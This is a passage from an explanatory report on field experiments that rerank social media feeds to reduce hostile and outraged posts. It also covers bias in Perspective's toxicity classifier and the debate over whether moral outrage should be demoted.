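In the May 2026 version of the paper, the team reports that people with less toxic feeds spent less time on the three platforms and saw less content and fewer advertisements. Some switched to platforms that the extension didn't change. The drop in time spent on Facebook reported in an earlier version was close to the drop under the six-month experiment's ranking with penalties, although that ranking hid nothing. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which may be why they engage with it.

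Participants also wrote less toxic posts themselves. This matters for predicting what would happen if everyone on a platform had the same ranking, because people who write less abuse also improve other people's feeds.

In a follow-up titled *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, their extension hid every post or comment with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD (p = .003), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

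To check whether hiding any posts would upset people, the researchers hid a similar share of harmless posts for another group, whose mental health didn't change. They think the filter made people lonelier by hiding nasty posts from friends, which would have shown them what their friends were arguing about. The harm was larger for people whose feeds had more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the reader's own side.

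A surprising result from a sample this size needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. The six-month experiment found no change in well-being, with a much narrower interval, though it used a different measure. It also moved toxic posts lower in the feed instead of removing them, and moving a friend's rude post down may do less harm than removing it. Jigsaw, which built the classifier, helped fund the mental health study, and the result is awkward for the company.

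### A new feed on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds, so researchers there don't need a browser extension. One team compared three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes the trial, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

The 2,000 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, got one of these feeds at random:

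- an engagement-based feed modelled on those of X and Meta
- the most recent posts first
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which demoted people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely

The third feed, the diversified one, combines penalties and rewards, much like the Perspective ranking with penalties, and also limits the loudest users. The engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

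People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but Northwestern University reports no effect on how they themselves felt about their opponents. The engagement-based feed also didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, whereas Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a drop in toxic writing in their experiment. Much of the benefit also applied to the chronological feed, which likewise contained less contentious material. In Jia and colleagues' mock feed, chronological order also did about as well as scoring the posts.

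Bluesky's users lean left, so these feeds had fewer arguments between the parties to begin with than X or Facebook would.

### Changing the order without scoring tone

Around the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta to test whether turning off engagement ranking on Facebook and Instagram would reduce people's dislike of the other party. They gave some users a chronological feed, which changed the political content people saw and lowered engagement. It had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, as recounted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In related experiments on Facebook, the academics showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources, and neither change affected polarization.

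In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The ordinary feed in the comparison therefore had less misinformation than usual for part of the study, which could have hidden some harm caused by the normal algorithm. Their evidence concerns misinformation, so it's a guess that the same thing happened with hostility.

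Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching the feed algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. Switching it off had no significant effect on either. Affective polarization didn't change in either case.

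The researchers attribute the difference to the algorithm changing whom people follow. Users who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the same accounts and so still saw their posts in the chronological feed. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since only some users had initially chosen the chronological feed.

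People who have spent years on an engagement-based platform follow accounts that the old ranking helped them choose, and any experiment with existing users has to work with those accounts. Someone who joined a platform that had used bridging from the start might follow different ones. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that leaving Facebook entirely in 2018 reduced polarization, which fits the idea that reordering a feed leaves much of the relevant content in place.

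The most drastic change to a feed was in India, where the experiment behind *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) showed randomly chosen posts to some of the 8 million users of a video platform. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts on average, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. Those who had seen the least toxic content before the change saw more of it afterwards, about 13 posts instead of 10, because the algorithm had been keeping such posts out of their feeds.

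Researchers have also changed the sources in people's feeds. Levy (2021) encouraged Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views, and affective polarization fell. But Bail and colleagues (2018), cited by Piccardi and colleagues, found that exposure to opposing views on Twitter could increase polarization, a risk Ovadya had warned about.

### How the effects compare

The thermometer column gives the change in warmth toward the other party, except where marked "gap". A dash means there is no comparable figure.

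| Experiment | Change made | Platform | People | Length | Thermometer (degrees) | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down | X | 727 | 1 week | +2.1 | No clear change in preprint; slightly lower in published version |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts up | X | 529 | 1 week | −2.5 | No clear change in preprint |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings | Facebook, X, Reddit | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap −1.5 (p = .06) | Mixed by platform |
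| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | 742 | 6 weeks | – | Less time, fewer ads seen |
| Northwestern University | New feeds | Bluesky | 2,000 | 8 weeks | – | No clear change |
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological feed | Facebook, Instagram | Large sample | 3 months | No detectable effect on polarization | Time −20% and −10% |
| Meta, 2020 | Fewer reshares or like-minded sources | Facebook | Large samples | – | No detectable effect on polarization | – |
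| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No detectable effect on polarization | +0.14 SD on; −0.06 SD off (p = .08) |
| Levy | Opposing news | Facebook | – | – | Polarization fell | – |
| *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* | Random posts | Indian video platform | 8 million | 1 month | – | Time −35% |

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies, all meant to reduce partisan animosity. The average treatment reduced it by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, more than twice as much as a week of cleaner feeds on X, but the effect faded within two weeks.

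A feed doesn't have this problem in the same way, because people come back to it every day and a platform can keep the ranking in place. Piccardi and colleagues make this point, though they last asked participants about the other party the day after the experiment. It isn't clear that the effect grows much with repetition. If each week of a better feed added two degrees, the six-month experiment should have produced a very large change, but the change was about a degree and a half. Either the effect levels off early or that experiment changed too little of what people saw.

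People often summarize the X experiment as "three years of polarization in a week". This comparison converts a two-degree change into years of average growth in polarization. It doesn't mean that three more weeks would undo another nine years.

Westwood, one of the researchers behind the pooled analysis, doubts that individual treatments will be enough without more systematic changes. A change in ranking is easy to scale, whereas the team says in Olson (2025), *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, that real dialogue remains the most effective approach but is difficult to scale.

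### Why the results disagree

The results probably differ mostly because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts that the algorithm would have promoted, but keeps hostile posts by anyone the user follows. It also changes the amount of news, entertainment and content from strangers. Some of these changes could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to cause the harm.

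Statistical power also matters, because a study that reports "no detectable effect" can have missed a small one. Gauthier and colleagues' reported estimate and p-value for switching X's algorithm on imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03 SD on an index of partisanship and affective polarization. The pooled effect in the six-month experiment was 0.027 SD. The indexes differ, but Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Low power is less likely to explain the null results of the Meta experiments, which were much larger than most academic studies.

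Participants in the X experiment also had unusually high exposure to the intervention. The researchers required at least 5% political content, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, and asked people to use X only through the browser. Politics and social issues made up 32% of what participants saw, and participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day (the median was 19). Participants in the six-month experiment averaged 3 minutes a day of X on their computers, including those who never used it. Politics is a much smaller part of Facebook, so there are fewer hostile posts for a ranking to move there.

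The X experiment recruited people between 7 July and 14 August 2024, a period that included an assassination attempt and Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Tempers were high, which may have made hostile posts more potent. But the Meta experiments also took place around a bitter election and found no effect, so a tense campaign can't be enough to produce one. Only repeating the X experiment in a quiet year would show how much the timing mattered.

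### Whether a whole platform would see larger effects

All of these effects are small. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, but the evidence for this differs considerably between phones, friends' posts and creators.

The simplest option is to reach phones as well. If the extension changed 40% of what participants saw on social media, and effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing everything would raise an effect of 0.027 SD to about 0.07 SD (0.027 ÷ 0.4), which is still small. Proportional growth is doubtful, since cutting hostile posts on X by 91% had no larger effect than increasing them by 23%.

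The effect could build up through friends' posts. If a ranking cuts everyone's exposure to toxic posts by 10%, and people write 3% fewer toxic posts for each 10% cut, their friends then see 3% fewer and write about 1% fewer in turn. As this repeats, the total cut in exposure approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14%. The extra reduction is useful, but its size depends on how strongly people respond to what they see.

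The trials had mixed results on what people post. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found less toxic writing after six weeks of filtering. The Bluesky trial and the X experiment found no significant change, although neither result rules out a small one. In India, users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts but spent 35% less time on the platform, so they apparently shared more toxic posts per minute than before. Some people evidently seek out toxic posts and share them.

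Whom people follow might matter more in the long run. If a ranking leads new users toward calmer accounts, they'll keep seeing those accounts even if the algorithm later changes. The results from X suggest that rankings can have this kind of influence, since seven weeks of an algorithm changed whom some people followed.

A change across a whole platform could also be less effective than a trial suggests. When an extension hid toxic posts, users who missed them went elsewhere. If one company demotes hostile posts and its rivals don't, the people who most like such posts may move to those rivals, along with the politicians who write for them. That would make the first platform look better without reducing public polarization.

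### Writing to please the score

A senator with two million followers won't notice that a few hundred of them have a different feed. If every follower had it, the senator's staff would notice within days and try to find out what kinds of posts the new system ranked higher.

They might respond by being fairer to the other party. It would be cheaper to change the wording. Compare two invented posts about a vote on school funding:

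- "These crooks just robbed our kids again. Disgusting."
- "My heart goes out to every child who lost a teacher today. I keep asking myself how my colleagues across the aisle can live with what they've done."

The second would probably do much better on compassion and curiosity, and it contains no insults. But it blames the same people for the same thing, so a reader from the other party might find it just as infuriating, or more so.

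Authors could evade the scoring method on X in a different way. It moved a post down only if the post expressed at least four hostile attitudes, so an author could express three without being demoted. A writer with access to a similar language model could test drafts until one scored below four. The program that drafts Community Notes already does something somewhat similar when it discards drafts that seem unlikely to please raters.

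Some of this imitation might be harmless or even useful. If readers react mainly to insults, a politician who drops the insults for selfish reasons still makes the feed less hostile. Whether readers do react mainly to insults is an open question. The people who wrote the posts in the X experiment didn't know their posts were being scored, so the two-degree effect may not carry over to posts rewritten to avoid the penalty.

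A platform could keep the formula secret or change it often to limit gaming. But creators can only respond to a reward they understand, so secrecy would weaken the incentive that Ovadya wanted to create. The hoped-for benefit and the gaming both come from people adapting to the score, so forecasts should account for both. If the score relied on votes from actual opponents, it would be harder to raise through phrasing alone, although organised groups could still vote dishonestly.

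To measure any of this, researchers would have to change the feeds of some whole communities but not others, so that only some authors faced the new incentive. A platform could divide the communities by language, region or forum. On Bluesky, outside researchers could start smaller, by checking whether authors whose readers use MySky begin to write differently from those whose readers don't.

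## Whose speech is demoted, and whether moral outrage should be

A ranking that demotes hostile posts can treat writers unfairly in two ways. Its classifier may mistake acceptable speech for hostile speech, for example by giving a friendly remark a high toxicity score because of the dialect it is written in. The classifier may also score a post correctly, but the penalty may still be wrong because the writer had good reason to be angry. Better training data might fix the dialect error, but it can't settle whether a justified complaint should lose readers for being angry.

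### Dialect

Most of the evidence on mistakes concerns Perspective's toxicity score, and much of it is several years old. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared phrases in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, with their equivalents in general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity. "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect don't consider toxic, scored 95%. Toxicity has a weight of −1/8 in the field experiment's formula, so this difference alone would lower a post's overall score by 0.89 ÷ 8, or about 0.11, which is twice the largest possible penalty for moral outrage.

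A few phrases can't show how common such errors were, so the researchers also ran Perspective on large collections of tweets in December 2018. In two collections that other researchers had built to study abuse, toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45. In random samples of ordinary tweets, the correlation was only 0.06 for the dialect and 0.04 for users who had said they were African American. The average disadvantage was therefore much smaller than the abuse collections suggest, though a classifier can handle most tweets well and still badly misjudge the few that contain a word like "ass". The best-known figure from this research, that classifiers label tweets in the dialect as offensive about twice as often, comes from models that Sap and colleagues trained, not from Perspective.

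The labels in the training data seem to be a large part of the problem. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

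Hiring more Black raters might do less than giving all raters this information, because *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters' race made no difference to how toxic they rated the dialect. But raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

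Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, used tweets, YouTube data and interviews to compare Perspective with several other tools, and found that most of the tools still showed bias. In one example, Perspective gave a comment with the words "The police murder us" a higher toxicity score than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully". A feed that used those scores would rank a protest below a comment that is close to a threat.

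### Identity words and sarcasm

Jigsaw's own early tests showed that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. Words for minorities appear often in abusive comments, so the model had learned to associate the words with toxicity. Jigsaw published the problem, changed the model and ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports that in later tests, which used toxic and harmless English sentences with different identity words swapped in, the AUC-ROC was between 0.96 and 1.0 for every word.

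Such a test covers only sentences like the ones in it. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) put each of 2,671 words from television news into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered [word] to themselves". For each of the words "gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women", at least one of the five sentences got a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. These scores came after Jigsaw's first fix, though the 2022 figures may describe a newer model than the one tested here.

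The researchers also asked people to rate 219 passages from three news programmes for incivility and compared their ratings with Perspective's scores.

| Programme | Incivility, human raters (1–10) | Toxicity, Perspective (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox News, conservative) | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC, liberal) | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| *PBS NewsHour* (public television) | 3.87 | 0.17 |

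People found Maddow's show clearly less civil than the *NewsHour*, but Perspective scored it as slightly more civil. The *NewsHour* reports on violence, sex crimes and minorities, and words common in that coverage raised its incivility scores. Maddow's incivility was mostly sarcasm, which Perspective did not detect. A passage mocking President Trump as someone who would claim to have invented baseball and rap got 7.63 from the human raters and 0.10 from Perspective. A *Hannity* passage that called people in the media "psychos" got 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from Perspective.

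This comparison shows how a political bias could arise without anyone intending it. If one side's popular writers insult people bluntly and the other side's do it with irony, a toxicity penalty will mostly affect the blunt ones. It would also favour educated contempt over plain rudeness within either party. The comparison doesn't prove that Perspective is biased against conservatives, since it covers only one host from each side, and the human raters also found *Hannity* the least civil of the three.

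The six-month field experiment could show whose posts actually moved down, once the researchers analyse the text of what participants saw.

### Different readers, different insults

Some apparent mistakes are disagreements among readers. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Jigsaw, had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control group was neither. Each comment got five ratings from each group.

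On average the groups differed little. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were about 4% lower than for an LGBTQ rater, and there was no detectable difference between control and African American raters. The largest gap was over threats, where the control group's odds were 29% lower than the African American group's. But disagreements over individual comments went in both directions, so they partly cancel out in the averages. For about 12% of comments, the control group's mean toxicity rating differed from that of each other group by at least a point on a four-point scale. Any two groups of five raters would sometimes differ by that much, so not all of these differences reflect identity. The table shows some of the most extreme cases.

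| Comment | Perspective | Control raters who called it toxic | Raters from the group concerned who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic guess that a man who shot two police officers is "mentally ill", not a terrorist, because he's white | 0.78 | 100% | 0% |
| Remark that a story left out that the killer was black and the victims white | 0.38 | 0% | 100% |
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | 0.50 | 80% | 0% |
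| Claim that homosexuality deviates from normal behaviour | 0.74 | 0% | 100% |

The comment about the shooter is the most relevant to moral outrage, because its author was angry at what they saw as a racist double standard. All five control raters called it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. For most comments where the groups disagreed like this, Perspective's score was closer to the control group's view.

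Training on a different group's ratings doesn't simply fix this. A model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the LGBTQ group's ratings did better than the control group's model on a test set of hate speech (AUC-ROC 0.79 against 0.75) but worse on ordinary news comments (0.87 against 0.90). These scores also depend on who was chosen to label the test sets.

A platform could borrow the lower-rate rule from diverse approval and penalise a post only if both groups find it hostile. None of the four comments in the table would then lose points. This would protect the complaint about a double standard and the relative who is afraid, but also the remark about the black killer and the one about homosexuality, which only the people they were about found toxic. The rule would therefore give a minority little protection from insults that others don't notice.

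### The outrage scores and a closed tool

A search found no audit of Perspective's moral outrage and alienation scores. The toxicity audits can't substitute for one, because outrage is a different judgment and the known raters for the outrage score leaned left. A simple audit would use pairs of posts that express the same anger in nearly the same words about different things, such as a police shooting and a prosecutor who released a violent offender. Democrats and Republicans would both rate the posts. If they rated the posts in a pair as equally outraged but the classifier scored them differently, that would be evidence of bias. Perspective is about to close, so outsiders have only a few weeks left to run this audit.

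The closure also prompted a broader criticism from Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, they review 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and argue that researchers had come to depend on a tool they could neither inspect nor control. Several of their points about its toxicity scores also apply to a feed ranked by any closed classifier.

Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known test set with a later version, the number of texts that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The same formula could therefore produce a different feed after an update, and the treatment in a long experiment could change halfway through without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that this happened in the six-month field experiment, but researchers could easily avoid the risk by using a model they can download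 and keep.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. If the bridging classifiers had the same limit, a long post that began with an angry story and ended with a generous conclusion would have been scored on the story alone.

Hartmann and colleagues write that outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but couldn't explain them. When it flagged a dialect too often, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of raters, their instructions, or the comments they were shown. The bridging scores are a partial exception. For six of them, the labelled comments and the raters' backgrounds are public, so researchers could at least trace some of the errors. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw may also look worse than its competitors because it disclosed more.

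Hartmann and colleagues' review of possible replacements is not very encouraging. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, just as Perspective did. Newer language models such as Llama Guard follow a written policy, so whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as hostile. The review compared these tools without running them, so it can't show which makes fewer mistakes about dialect or sarcasm. A language model given the whole conversation should have an advantage, because it can check whether someone is quoting an insult or making one. But it may need to know who the author is to recognise a reclaimed slur, and a platform would then have to keep sensitive data about the people it was trying to protect.

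### The case for outrage

Suppose the classifier made none of these errors. A tenant posts that her landlord ignored mould for two years while her children got sick, and that he should be ashamed of himself. The landlord, who can easily be polite because he doesn't live with the mould, replies that he values every resident and thanks them for their patience. The classifier would score the tenant's post high for moral outrage and the landlord's reply high for respect, so the formula would tend to rank his reply higher.

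Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara defended moral outrage in 2018, arguing that critics had overlooked its benefits, especially in motivating collective action and help that requires personal sacrifice, according to a summary in The Psychologist. People learn from others' anger that many of their peers consider something unjust. In one study they cite, described by Penn State, women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. Those who got angry were more likely to say they would act for equal pay, and more likely to take part in political action later. Outrage also leads people to punish those who break moral rules, which can deter others.

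In Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?*, Spring argues that when someone angrily accuses another person of prejudice, people often treat the anger as a worse offence than the prejudice, and the accused never has to answer. This happens more to some groups than to others. People more often see Black women as inappropriately angry, and they see even mild anger from a Black man as extreme. Some scholars conclude that reducing anger for the sake of harmony helps preserve an unfair status quo.

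If that is right, a classifier could predict readers' reactions accurately and still be unfair. It is trained to predict how readers perceive a post, so if they perceive the same words as angrier when a Black author writes them, it may learn to associate that author's style with outrage and reproduce the readers' prejudice.

### The case against online outrage

In *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, a 2019 reply to Spring and colleagues, Brady and Crockett accept that outrage can do good and that people often use calls for civility to protect unjust arrangements. But they doubt that social media is a good place for outrage, because anger makes people worse at weighing risks and long-term consequences, and posting takes so little effort that outrage no longer indicates which causes matter most. At the time, 245 migrant children were still separated from their parents, while much of the public's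 anger was about Trump calling Stormy Daniels "Horseface".

They also point out that outrage can silence the people it is supposed to help. Angry users drove the actor Leslie Jones, a Black woman, off Twitter for appearing in a *Ghostbusters* film. In one survey, 27% of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed. This is a good reason to demote harassment, but a platform could do that by penalising insults, threats and identity attacks, without penalising the tenant as well.

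There is also evidence that platforms encourage people to express more outrage. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. If a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small and comes from observational data, but two experiments with 240 people in total supported it. Users also expressed more outrage if others in their network did. So some of the outrage on a feed reflects what gets likes and shares, though people who learn to express more anger may still mean it.

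In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a tweet, and asked other people to judge the same tweets. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, this overestimate made people think that their whole network was more outraged, more extreme and more hostile to the other side than it was.

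That supports demoting posts that readers will take as furious, because readers' view of the other party depends on what they perceive. But it also casts doubt on Perspective's labels, because its raters had to judge what the author felt, and readers in this study got that judgment wrong. If the raters made the same error, the classifier learned it from them, and authors lose points for anger they didn't feel.

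Whether online outrage helps a cause is partly a factual question. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) studied 24,785 petitions and nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to them. Petitions whose posts expressed one standard deviation more outrage got about 7% more likes and 10% more reposts, but no more signatures. The same increase in prosocial language, such as "generous" or "selfless", went with 16% more signatures and no clear increase in likes or reposts.

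This counts against the view that outrage recruits allies. It also suggests that engagement ranking may be hiding the posts that do. However, the data are correlational, and signing is a modest form of action. Signatures don't show whether anger brings people to a march or pressures a company into fixing something. Outrage was also indirectly linked to more signatures through extra reposts, so demoting angry posts might remove the one benefit they had.

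These findings support ending the reward for outrage more strongly than they support penalising it. If people learn from likes to be angrier, a platform can give less weight to predicted likes and replies. Angry posts would then lose their artificial advantage without being penalised. Subtracting points for outrage is justified only if an angry post is also worse for readers than a calm one that is equally true and important. The field experiment can't show this because it didn't test the outrage penalty separately. Dropping that penalty but keeping the ones for threats and identity attacks would meet much of the objection, probably with little loss, though the size of the loss is unknown.

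### How well the designers' answers hold up

Designers of bridging systems say they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. This goal answers Spring's objection quite well, but the Perspective formula doesn't achieve it, because it has no term for whether a complaint is justified or productive. The tenant could gain points for telling a personal story, but a story about her holiday would earn her just as many. MySky's attempt to separate useful anger from provocation is closer to the stated goal, but it requires a more political judgment about which anger is useful.

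Another answer is that demotion isn't deletion. A demoted post does still exist, and people can find it, link to it and reply to it. But if a reader looks at only the first 20 posts in a batch of 50, a post that falls from 30th to 45th loses nothing, while one that falls from 10th to 25th loses that reader entirely. Its author gets no notice, has nothing to appeal against and can't easily tell a penalty from a lack of interest, whereas someone whose post is deleted can at least see that someone made a decision about it.

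User choice is the best answer to the charge that a few people are imposing their taste on everyone. On Bluesky, a reader who wants angry posts can pick another feed or change MySky's settings. But this protects readers more than writers. If most people keep the default, the tenant still loses most of her audience. Letting people opt out also weakens the system's effect on incentives. If the people who most enjoy outrage all opt out, politicians who write for them have no reason to change, which was Ovadya's objection to letting users choose their own rankings.

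### Who should choose the weights

Somebody still has to set the default, and in the field experiment it was a small group of researchers, using definitions from Jigsaw and labels that came partly from a few liberal raters in one metropolitan area. That is acceptable for an experiment with volunteers, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users would need a better claim to the authority to set it, since the choice can affect which causes succeed. Crockett, who worked on both Twitter studies of outrage, warns in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* that technology companies can influence "the success or failure of collective movements". She was criticising the amplification of outrage, but suppressing it would give companies the same power.

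Ovadya's answer was that the affected public should decide democratically. If a plain majority vote set the weights, a large group could vote to demote a smaller group's anger, which is the same weakness Community Notes had under majority rule. Requiring agreement from every major group would avoid this, but if they couldn't agree, the default weights would stay in force, which would favor whoever had chosen them.

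Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the communities most affected help define toxicity, and that the tool's operators publish disagreements between groups instead of averaging them. They also want independent auditors and a public record of what changed after each audit. These measures would not settle how far to demote an outraged post, but they would let people see what the disagreement is about.

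As a simpler first step, a platform could publish its weights and report how far posts move, on average, by party, dialect and topic. If posts about police violence fell ten places and equally angry posts about taxes fell two, the platform would have to explain the difference or change the formula.
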